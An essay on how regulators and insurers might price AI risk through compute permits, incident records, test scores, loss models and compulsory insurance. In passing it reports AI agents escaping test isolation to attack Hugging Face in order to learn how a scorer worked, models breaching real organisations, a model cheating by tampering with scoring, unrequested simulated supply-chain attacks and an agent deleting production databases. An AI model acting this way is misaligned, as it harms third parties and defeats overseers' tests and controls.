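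The proof treats a company's allowance as fixed, but under the scheme's formula the allowance grows with the company's computing. A company exactly at the benchmark would eventually receive enough allowances to cover all its computing, and a more efficient company would have more allowances to sell as it computed more. The scheme would still reward companies for using less power per FLOP, but it wouldn't necessarily limit the number of FLOP.

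Bornstein and Bedi count it as a success when a company learns to do the same work with fewer resources, but in Christoph's scheme this is a loophole. Bornstein and Bedi argue that efficiency also helps safety, because it would stop a few giant companies from controlling the most powerful AI. But more efficient methods would also let more companies build dangerous models and make them harder for a regulator to track.

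Their survey of other market tools includes a refundable deposit, which is aimed more directly at safety. An AI company would pay the deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The regulator wouldn't need to estimate the risk in advance, but it would have to choose the size of the deposit and prove which model was to blame. A deposit would work best for harms that appear soon after release, and it could deter a developer only up to the amount paid in.

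## Attempts to measure AI risk with incidents, tests and loss models

A regulator could replace a charge on compute with one based on the harm AI systems have already done, their behavior in tests, or an estimate of the losses they are likely to cause. All three are more closely related to harm than a FLOP count is, but they are harder to measure. They also differ in whether they can be added up across firms and in how easily a developer could manipulate them.

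### Incident records

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which gathers news stories and other reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its editors group the reports about one event into a single numbered incident. In Incident 1, YouTube's app for children showed them disturbing videos. In Incident 4, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The two count equally in the database's total. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in the world's news. It separately tracks hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

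Stanford's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. That rise could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists wrote about it more. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a measure of exposure, the amount of activity that could have gone wrong. If one developer has 40 incidents in a billion conversations and another has 10 in 50 million, the second developer's incident rate is five times as high even though it had fewer incidents.

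The risk of self-driving cars can be properly measured as a rate of insurance claims per mile. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the insurer Swiss Re compared the claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo had nine property damage claims, compared with an expected 78, and two injury claims, compared with an expected 26. Two claims is a small number to base a price on, but the method is sound because Waymo logs every mile and the insurer has data on human drivers' claims. Chatbot companies could count conversations in the same way, but the rate would be less useful because conversations differ so much in risk, for example between one about cooking and one about nerve agents.

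The registers also lack loss figures, and a levy charged per incident would be the same for small and large losses. A Brazilian court ordered Google to pay R$20,000, about $4,000, after its Gemini model wrongly named a man as the owner of a betting site. The fatal Arizona crash was 2,500 times as costly, based on the $10 million that American agencies place on a death.

No AI catastrophe has been recorded, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were 45 percent a year, five years would still pass without one about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So five years without a catastrophe can't rule out an annual risk of 45 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Everyone thinks the risk was lower than that, but for reasons other than the number of past catastrophes.

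### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. It found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

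Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

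These are among the best-documented AI incidents. The published accounts include counts of agents, messages and systems, but as far as they show, nobody has estimated what the incidents cost. Cleaning the 15 systems would have cost $150,000 in total if each cost $10,000, or $15 million if each cost $1 million because engineers had to rebuild it and replace every password it held. Neither figure includes the time staff at the three organisations spent working out what had happened.

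The intrusions are hard to count. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or 700, and Anthropic's disclosure as one, three or 15. The public also doesn't know roughly how many test runs there were. Four breaches in 10,000 runs would be alarming, while four in 10 million would suggest rather good containment. A register would have shown nothing for Anthropic in May, although at least one of the breaches had probably already happened.

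A charge per incident would make that delay worse. Developers hold most of the evidence about what their agents do, so they could lower their bill by searching their logs less carefully. New York's 72-hour reporting rule counters this by penalizing failure to report, but a developer can't report incidents it hasn't looked for. Incident records are fairly closely tied to harm but very easy to game, and they can be added together only after someone assigns each incident a monetary value.

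### What a test score measures

Tests have the advantage that an evaluator can run them before release. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. It gives a model tasks of different lengths, where the length is the time a skilled person needs, and fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

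In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. (A model can cheat by tampering with the scoring, for example, instead of doing the task.) A tax of $1 million per hour of horizon would therefore be either $11.3 million or more than $270 million, depending on how the cheating runs were counted.

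It isn't obvious which convention a tax should use. A cheated run is weak evidence of whether the model can do the work, so someone measuring ability would leave it out. But a model that gets around its instructions is arguably more dangerous, so someone measuring risk might want to tax it more. METR also warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper figure is not a sound basis for a tax.

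The choice of test affects estimates of AI's abilities as much as the scoring does. Cybench and BountyBench test hacking ability with 40 tasks each. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, while BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. In late 2025, a leading model could complete 55 percent of the Cybench tasks, and the best recorded result on BountyBench was 12.5 percent.

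Horizons and scores also can't be meaningfully added together across models. Two models with ten-hour horizons are not equivalent to one with a twenty-hour horizon, so nobody could cap the industry's total horizon the way the European Union caps tonnes of emissions.

### A rate from a simulation

Some safety tests produce figures that look more like probabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) on targets outside its assignment, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

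This is much better evidence than a count of news stories. It has a numerator and a denominator, and it measures dangerous behaviour, not general ability. But 29.2 percent is the chance of an attack given the test's situation, with the safeguards off. An expected loss needs several more numbers:

expected loss = tasks × share of tasks like the test × attack rate × share that safeguards miss × damage per attack

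Suppose customers give the model 1 million long tasks a year, one in 10,000 resembles the test, safeguards stop 99 percent of attacks, and a successful attack costs $2 million. The expected loss is about $580,000 a year. If instead one task in 100 resembles the test and safeguards stop only half the attacks, the same test result gives an expected loss of $2.9 billion a year, five thousand times as much.

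The number of real tasks that resemble the test is probably the hardest figure to estimate, because evaluators design tests to provoke bad behaviour. A model may also act differently if it detects that it is in a simulation. A developer whose tax depended on the result could train its model to pass that test.

### From an attack scenario to an expected loss

The remaining approach is to estimate every number in such a chain and multiply them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Many of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risk. Their basic formula for yearly losses is

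expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one scenario, a gang of about ten criminals with about $1 million attacks companies of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public website. The gang steals data, encrypts files, and demands ransoms averaging roughly $100,000.

To estimate the chance of success, the model splits the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. The gang has to succeed at every step, so the model multiplies the probabilities, each conditional on success at the step before. The first column of figures below gives the study's estimates for gangs that get no real help from AI. The second illustrates what happens if AI adds ten percentage points to each probability.

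| Step | Without AI | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 70% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 60% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 80% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 75% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 90% |
| All five | 10.9% | 22.7% |

A modest improvement at each step of an attack more than doubles its overall chance of success. Suppose 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year and a successful attack does $500,000 of damage. Without AI, the expected loss is $273 million a year. If AI improves each step and also raises both the number of gangs and the attempts each gang makes by half, the expected loss reaches about $1.3 billion a year.

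The baseline figures draw on police reports, security companies' data and past cases. No such data exist for the effect of AI, so Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate it, and nine agreed. The experts were given benchmark tasks of rising difficulty. For each task, they estimated what a factor in the ransomware model would be if criminals had an AI that could solve it. The model has ten factors, and each was paired with five tasks, so each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, a high and low bound, and a statement of confidence. The experts then discussed their differences in a workshop and made all the estimates again.

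This took so much labour that the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer.

### How far apart the estimates are

In the one scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, were up to 70 percent lower. After the model multiplied the estimates together, the human estimate of how much AI increases total losses was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

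A model that multiplies its factors can easily produce gaps of that size. If one expert's estimate of each of the four factors is 1.8 times another's, their totals differ by a factor of 10.5, even though neither expert would look unreasonable on any one factor.

Some of the human answers were also strange. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted criminals was a third of the figure for criminals without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. A pricing body could at best hope that such errors cancel out, and with nine experts they may not.

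The average (mean) matters more than usual here because an expected loss is an average. In the nine human experts' results, a minority of very high guesses raised the mean above the range containing the middle half of the estimates. A levy set at the median would therefore be far lower than one set at the mean.

Murray and colleagues found that the AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. A tax based on the model would therefore have given a small rebate for AI's use in state espionage. The simulated experts' rationale was that unreliable AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which cut off the high values and lowered the average, so part of the fall is an artefact of the method.

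The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and recommends them only for "relative and directional analysis". It still gives a good reason for publishing them. People who disagree about a number can find out exactly which factor they disagree on, which they can't do if they disagree about whether a risk is "high". Nuclear power and aviation took decades to get from rough guesses to respectable risk models.

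### What the model leaves out

A loss model is only partly better than test scores at providing a unit that firms could trade or an official could total. Its estimates are in dollars, which can be added, but the scenarios may overlap if the models are extended. One of the nine scenarios covers a criminal who steals and sells passwords, and its damage includes ransomware attacks by the buyers. Another covers ransomware gangs that break in by a different route, but anyone who extended the models to all cybercrime would have to avoid counting the same attack twice. Each scenario is also narrow, so the nine together fall well short of the total risk.

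The model assumes that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. Even excellent safeguards would therefore not change a developer's calculated losses. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for how likely a criminal is to get round the safeguards. This would fix the problem in principle, but it would require another estimate.

All nine scenarios begin with a human attacker. Seven months after the study appeared, the most discussed cyber incident of the year was a break-in at Hugging Face by agents with no human attacker behind them, which none of the scenarios covers. A model that multiplies up from the number of past attackers works poorly for a new kind of attack, because that number is zero and so is the resulting estimate.

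A tax also has to divide the loss among developers. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models and criminals' use of AI adds $1 billion a year to losses. If one company withdrew, the criminals would switch to another, so each company can claim that it adds nothing. Murray and colleagues use a method from game theory, the Shapley value, to divide the effect of AI among the factors in their model. The method credits each contributor with the average of what it would add across all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Applied to the three companies, it would charge each a third of the $1 billion. That division seems fair, but it would charge each company for harm that the company could not prevent by withdrawing alone.

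### A tax on misalignment

A formula can be far simpler than this and still depend on something nobody can measure. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose a Pigouvian tax on AI systems that pull the future away from what people want:

T = R × M

R is the revenue the system earns, used as a proxy for the size of its effect on the world. M is its degree of misalignment, from 0 to 1. The charge ranges from nothing for a perfectly aligned system to all of the revenue for a perfectly misaligned one.

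A developer with $65 billion in revenue would owe $650 million for each 0.01 of M. The 3 percent revenue tax in Casar's bill is equivalent to setting M at 0.03 for every developer. To improve on that flat rate, officials would have to be able to distinguish a developer whose M is 0.03 from one whose M is 0.04.

Konya and colleagues would measure M against what they call the will of humanity, which they picture as a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future. Each cell would show how much that person wants the statement to come true. A sample of people from every country, including people without internet access, would vote on some of the statements, and software would predict the rest. A language model would then forecast the consequences of an AI system's outputs and compare them with the table. An international organisation with its own endowment would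 look after the table to protect it from corruption.

Nobody has built the table, and whoever maintained it would still have to decide how to combine the views of people who disagree. Konya and colleagues take no firm position on how to do that. Suppose 60 percent of people want AI to take over lorry driving, 40 percent don't, and a system with $1 billion in revenue speeds up the change. The formula gives an exact tax of $400 million if M is the share of people who object, zero under majority rule, and $1 billion if a large minority can veto the change.

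Revenue is also a weak proxy for impact. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack were in a test and earned nothing, so the tax on them would have been zero at any value of M. A developer that releases its model for free download would also pay little or nothing. Faivre and Cen argue that policymakers should match AI taxes to specific harms. M instead combines ransomware, lost jobs and political bias into one number.

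The proposal has been useful in one respect, by making explicit that a Pigouvian tax on misalignment needs measures of both impact and misalignment. Konya and colleagues describe their solutions as sketches or hypotheses, and they exclude superintelligent systems, whose cost to humanity they think might be unlimited.

### Whether a ranking would be enough

Konya and colleagues also suggest a licence that a developer keeps only while its system stays above some threshold of alignment. This needs much less precision than the tax, because an error of 0.01 in M changes every tax bill but changes a licensing decision only for a system close to the threshold.

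The same reasoning supports using rough estimates to rank developers. Forecasters who can't say whether a model will cause $1 million or $1 billion of damage may still agree that it is riskier than another. Errors that affect every developer equally cancel out in a comparison. If the British institute's simulation produces attacks at three times the real-life rate, it presumably does so for both Astra and Sol, and Astra's rate is still higher.

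A ranking could decide which developer inspectors visit first and how to divide a bill whose total is already fixed. For example, five developers could split the hypothetical $20 million cost of New York's office by rank, with the safest paying one share, the next paying two, and so on up to five. Their charges would run from about $1.3 million to $6.7 million. Moving up one place would save a developer about $1.3 million, whereas an equal split would give it no saving for being safer.

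The reward is still small for work that might cost $50 million, and the ranking can't be used to work out how large it should be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* defines efficient spending on safety as the level at which the cost of one more precaution equals its benefit to society, with both measured in dollars. If all five developers became ten times safer, or ten times more dangerous, their ranks and charges would not change. Christoph's permits also require more than a ranking, because a risk weight has to reflect how many times riskier one training run is than another.

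Even the ranking can depend on the method. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a METR time horizon of about 12 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's is 11.3 or 270 hours depending on the method, which puts it either just below Claude Opus 4.6 or far above it. The British test ran without safeguards, so a developer with a badly behaved model and excellent safeguards might rank last on that test but first in practice. A regulator could sensibly reduce the problem by using several tests and treating developers as tied unless most of the tests agree, but most developers would probably then be tied.

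An insurer could use a rough ranking to decide which developers to inspect or turn away, but to cover a developer, it has to set a premium and a coverage limit in dollars.

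## The commercial insurance market for AI losses

Insurers already carry a lot of AI risk, mostly under policies that don't mention AI, which they call silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that silent cover makes up more than 90 percent of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers didn't account for AI risk when they set the premiums for these policies, and many American insurers spent 2026 preparing to exclude it. A few specialists sold separate AI policies with fairly low limits.

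### How older policies may cover AI

A commercial policy usually specifies which injuries it covers but not what must cause them. If a warehouse robot crushes a visitor's foot, the owner's general liability policy covers accidental bodily injury, whatever kind of software controls the robot. The law firm Jones Day argues in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that existing policies cover many AI losses on this basis. The table pairs typical losses with objections an insurer might raise, drawing on Jones Day and articles in National Law Review.

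| Policy | AI loss it might cover | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| General or product liability | A self-driving vehicle injures someone | Harm from an AI system may not count as an accident |
| Errors and omissions | An AI tool makes a mistake in work for a client | Relying on AI may not count as a professional service |
| Directors and officers | Shareholders sue executives who exaggerated their AI's abilities | The claim may really concern the company's services |
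| Employment practices | A hiring tool discriminates against applicants | The policy may not clearly extend to automated decisions |
| Cyber | An AI tool exposes customers' data | Nobody may have breached the company's security |

Whether an insurance policy covers a loss caused by AI often depends on whether a person was involved. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a hypothetical AI note-taker that invents a crucial detail of a medical consultation. If the doctor reads the note, misses the mistake and fatally misdiagnoses the patient, the doctor's malpractice policy should pay. If the false note triggers a prescription that no doctor checks, the insurer has more room to dispute the claim.

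Cyber policies have a similar weakness, because they are usually written for losses caused by an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, leaving it with a three-month-old copy. Because the agent used valid credentials, Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) argues that a typical cyber policy would probably not cover such a loss.

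A developer whose agents attack someone else may also struggle to claim on its insurance. In *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the British law firm Stewarts considers the July attack on Hugging Face. A victim's cyber policy may well pay, because typical wording covers unauthorised access by a person or a machine. The developer's cyber policy wouldn't automatically cover its liability to the victim, and its errors and omissions policy would generally require an allegation that the developer itself did something wrong.

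### The new exclusions

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim arising from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

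Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion is for policies that cover executives and professional mistakes. Its definition of AI, as quoted by Jones Day, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could include a spam filter. This breadth may work against the insurer, because courts tend to interpret ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

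The standard clauses are narrower. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes the policy forms that much of the American market uses. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies.

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells one customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, and falsely tells another that a rival shop is under investigation for fraud. CG 40 47 removes cover for both the poisoning and the defamation, because it excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only the last of these, so the shop would still be covered for the poisoning. CG 35 08 applies to the separate coverage for products and completed work. It would exclude, for example, damage from a fire caused by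 a heater's AI-written instructions.

Small differences in wording can decide a claim. National Law Review warns that an exclusion for losses "arising out of" AI may apply even if AI was only one of several causes. If an employee uses a chatbot to draft a safety notice, edits it badly and posts it in the wrong building, the insurer could still deny a resulting claim because a chatbot was involved.

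An exclusion can also affect past conduct. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) explains that execut ​ives' and professional policies typically cover claims made during the policy period. If a company's model gave bad advice in 2025 and the client sues in 2027, the 2027 policy applies. An AI exclusion added in 2026 could therefore remove cover for a mistake the company made while its policy still covered AI.

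Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. But a filing only allows an insurer to use a clause, and the same article describes the rollout so far as limited. An AIG spokesman said the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Customers have therefore lost less cover than the number of filings suggests, though an insurer could add the clauses quickly after one year of heavy losses.

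Brokers are resisting AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. Verisk is still considering more exclusions, including one for AI agents.

Cyber insurers are clarifying how their wording applies to AI more often than they are excluding it, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Some British insurers are also adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. But Infosecurity Magazine describes cyber insurance with a $5 million limit that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

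The two trends could leave some physical injuries uninsured. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* reports that cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury. A company whose general liability policy contains CG 40 47 might therefore have no cover if its chatbot's advice hurts someone.

### Policies written for AI

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Its subsidiary HSB began selling a policy for small businesses in March 2026. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will sell small and medium-sized businesses a policy for AI agents from January 2027. The policy may pay when an agent exceeds its authority, sends money to the wrong place or runs up a huge bill for AI use.

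Several specialists work through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors insure unusual risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, co-founded by the former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, has backing from this market. It combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes requirements such as security, reliability and data privacy. To be certified, a company has to pass an audit and tests of its agent. In theory, an insurer can then set premiums for risks that somebody has examined.

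Testudo is a British AI insurer affiliated with Lloyd's. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it.

### From a test to a policy

Armilla AI, another Lloyd's specialist, gives the clearest public account of how testing an AI system leads to insurance cover. In January 2026 it raised its coverage limit to $25 million per customer. Armilla AI (2026) says the policy covers harmful outputs, agents' mistakes, data leaks, property damage and some regulatory costs, and each policy comes with an independent certification of the customer's AI system. These are the seller's own claims, and the announcement includes no prices, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

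Suppose a retailer wants to insure an agent that handles 2 million customer requests a year. Testers give the agent 10,000 requests and find 20 errors serious enough to cost somebody money. At that rate, 0.2 percent, the agent would make 4,000 such errors a year. If one error in 1,000 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $50,000, the insurer should expect four claims and $200,000 of losses. If it keeps 40 cents of each premium dollar for costs, profit and a margin for error, the premium is about $333,000.

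Twenty errors in 10,000 trials are consistent with a true error rate of about 0.12 to 0.31 percent, which would put the premium between roughly $200,000 and $515,000. The share of errors that become claims is a much bigger source of uncertainty, because testing can't reveal it. If the share is one in 100, the right premium is $3.3 million. A car insurer would estimate that share from its claims history, but AI insurers have little history to use.

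The limit protects the insurer if its estimates are wrong, because a $25 million policy pays no more than $25 million however many claims the retailer faces.

Policy conditions narrow the cover further. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies insure only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If the retailer replaced its model in March, January's tests would no longer apply to the model in use, so such a policy wouldn't cover the new model's mistakes. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, an exclusion that, read strictly, could apply to almost every large language model.

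Underwriters, who decide whether to insure a customer and at what price, now ask applicants for test results and details of human oversight. Help Net Security warns that an insurer can later treat the answers on the application form as promises and use them to deny a claim. If the retailer wrote that an employee approves every refund above $500, then skipped the check during the Christmas rush, it could lose its cover.

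### A thousand clients and one model

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million AI loss in a given year. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year (1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million), whether or not the clients' losses are linked.

If the clients' systems fail independently, actual losses will usually be fairly close to $10 million. If every client relies on the same model and they all fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

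European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. This means being able to pay 19 claims, or $19 million, in the independent case and the full $1 billion in the shared case. Premiums provide part of the money and investors the rest. This example assumes that investors want an average profit of 8 percent a year for putting their money at risk, and it leaves out the insurer's running costs.

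| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money needed for a 1-in-200 year | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Money from investors | $8.3 million | $917 million |
| Premium per client | $10,700 | $83,300 |

The shared model makes the same cover almost eight times as expensive. Few clients would pay $83,300 a year to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million.

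Most real portfolios fall in between, and a 1-in-200 rule can leave out the risk that all clients fail together. Suppose each client has a 0.9 percent chance of failing on its own, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that they all fail together. The expected loss is still about $10 million. But the shared failure is rarer than once in 200 years, so the rule would require only about $18 million, slightly less than in the independent case. The insurer would satisfy the rule and still have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $1 billion.

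Kevin Kalinich, an executive at Aon, said that the insurance industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error.

Insurers can respond by capping what they pay for any one model's failure. With a cap of $100 million, the insurer in the example would survive, but each client would recover only $100,000 of its $1 million loss. Some insurers go further and exclude any AI failure that hits many customers at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An insurer can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance against its own large losses. But if many insurers' clients use the same model, the reinsurers then face the same risk of many claims from one failure.

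A shared model also weakens the incentive to take care. Of the $83,300 premium, about $73,300 pays investors for the risk of a common failure. A client can do little about a flaw in a developer's model except switch to a less popular model, which might not be any safer. The developer could fix the flaw but doesn't pay the premium.

### What the largest developers can buy

Anthropic warned in October 2026 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. The warning appears in its registration statement, a document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

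In another passage, quoted in National Law Review, Anthropic says it may be unable to obtain cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. It also says its existing insurance may not be enough for claims arising from misuse of its models or from the models' own behaviour.

A registration statement is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly because investors may sue over an omission. But the point about capacity is consistent with what Lewin-Smith says, and Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

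OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The company was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself.

Insurers that specialise in AI estimate that the biggest developers could face liabilities of tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps hundreds of billions. These insurers would benefit from more demand for cover, and the Wall Street Journal's report of their estimate doesn't include a calculation. Even the low end is far more than the policies on sale would cover. Munich Re estimates that global cyber insurance premiums came to nearly $15 billion in 2025, so a $100 billion loss would equal almost seven years of premiums.

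Large developers have much more money than any AI insurer offers in coverage. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A $50 million policy would add about 0.04 percent to that amount. The better reason to buy one is to reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the company's systems and is willing to risk some money on them.

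### Whether premiums pay for safety

Insurers pay for some testing or make their customers pay for it. Policies for AI risks often depend on simulations of how likely a system is to make mistakes. If insurers sold 1,000 such policies a year and each required $50,000 of testing, the testing would total $50 million a year, more than four times the current funding of CAISI, the federal testing center.

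Most of that work would go toward finding ordinary commercial errors, such as false refund promises and leaked customer records, because those lead to claims. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays $50 million whether a disaster costs $50 million or $50 billion, so it has a reason to make disasters less likely but no financial reason to make the largest ones smaller.

Premium discounts could also encourage safety. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes the theory that companies will make their systems safer to earn lower premiums. This is plausible for the retailer in the earlier example. Halving its agent's error rate would cut its premium by about $167,000 a year, which might pay for an engineer to work on reducing errors.

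The theory is much weaker for a frontier developer. If a $50 million policy cost 3 percent of its limit, the premium would be $1.5 million, and no discount could save the developer more than that. Under the hypothetical compute permits, the riskier developer could gain up to $140 million a year from better safeguards. A developer also has a reason to avoid insurers that ask for expensive tests if another insurer accepts a questionnaire.

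Insurance might discourage companies from looking for problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny cover to executives over a safety issue their company had reported internally. He meant this to give a voluntary safety agreement some force. But executives who expected to lose their cover might prefer that nobody put the issue in writing.

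American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results, but AI insurers don't appear to have created anything similar. The closest equivalents are the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard and Armilla's testing, but both help to sell policies. Insurers have as little reason as developers to pay for basic research that their competitors could use for free.

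No published account of this market identifies a frontier developer that trained, tested or released a model differently because of an insurance premium. This may have happened without being reported, since the policies are new and their terms are usually confidential. The reported effects mostly concern companies that use AI. Consultants are advising them to keep a list of their AI systems, have them tested independently and leave important decisions to people, in case insurers withdraw. Nobody has measured how many companies have followed this advice.

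## Compulsory insurance on the model of nuclear power

A law could require frontier developers to buy large insurance policies, which nobody now sells them. The United States has done something similar for nuclear power since 1957. Insurers at first refused to cover reactors, and companies were unwilling to build them without cover. The Price-Anderson Act overcame both problems by making private insurance compulsory and limiting what an operator could owe after an accident. Cristian Trout, a researcher now at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wants to adapt this system to AI.

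### How the nuclear system works

A reactor contains parts from hundreds of suppliers, so the victims of an accident could spend years working out whom to sue. Price-Anderson avoids this by channelling liability to the operator. In the American version of channelling, the operator's insurance pays for the damage even if a supplier, such as the company that made a valve, was at fault. After an accident serious enough to be legally classed as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that it was careless.

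The amounts in the table come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published in July 2025 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the damaged site | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
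| Surcharge if that may not be enough | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |

In total, more than $16 billion is available. The private layer was $450 million until January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The maximum payment per reactor rises with inflation every five years.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as industry self-insurance, because the owners of undamaged reactors help to pay for somebody else's accident. If an accident did $5 billion of damage, private insurance would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would pay the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. The operator at fault would owe the same amount per reactor as everyone else, so the second layer adds little to the good reason it already has to be careful, which is that it would lose its own plant. But the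 layer does give every operator a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants.

Nobody sets this money aside in advance. Owners pay it in annual instalments. According to an earlier NRC document, when the maximum was $121 million per reactor, no more than $19 million of it could be charged in any one year, so paying the full sum would have taken seven years.

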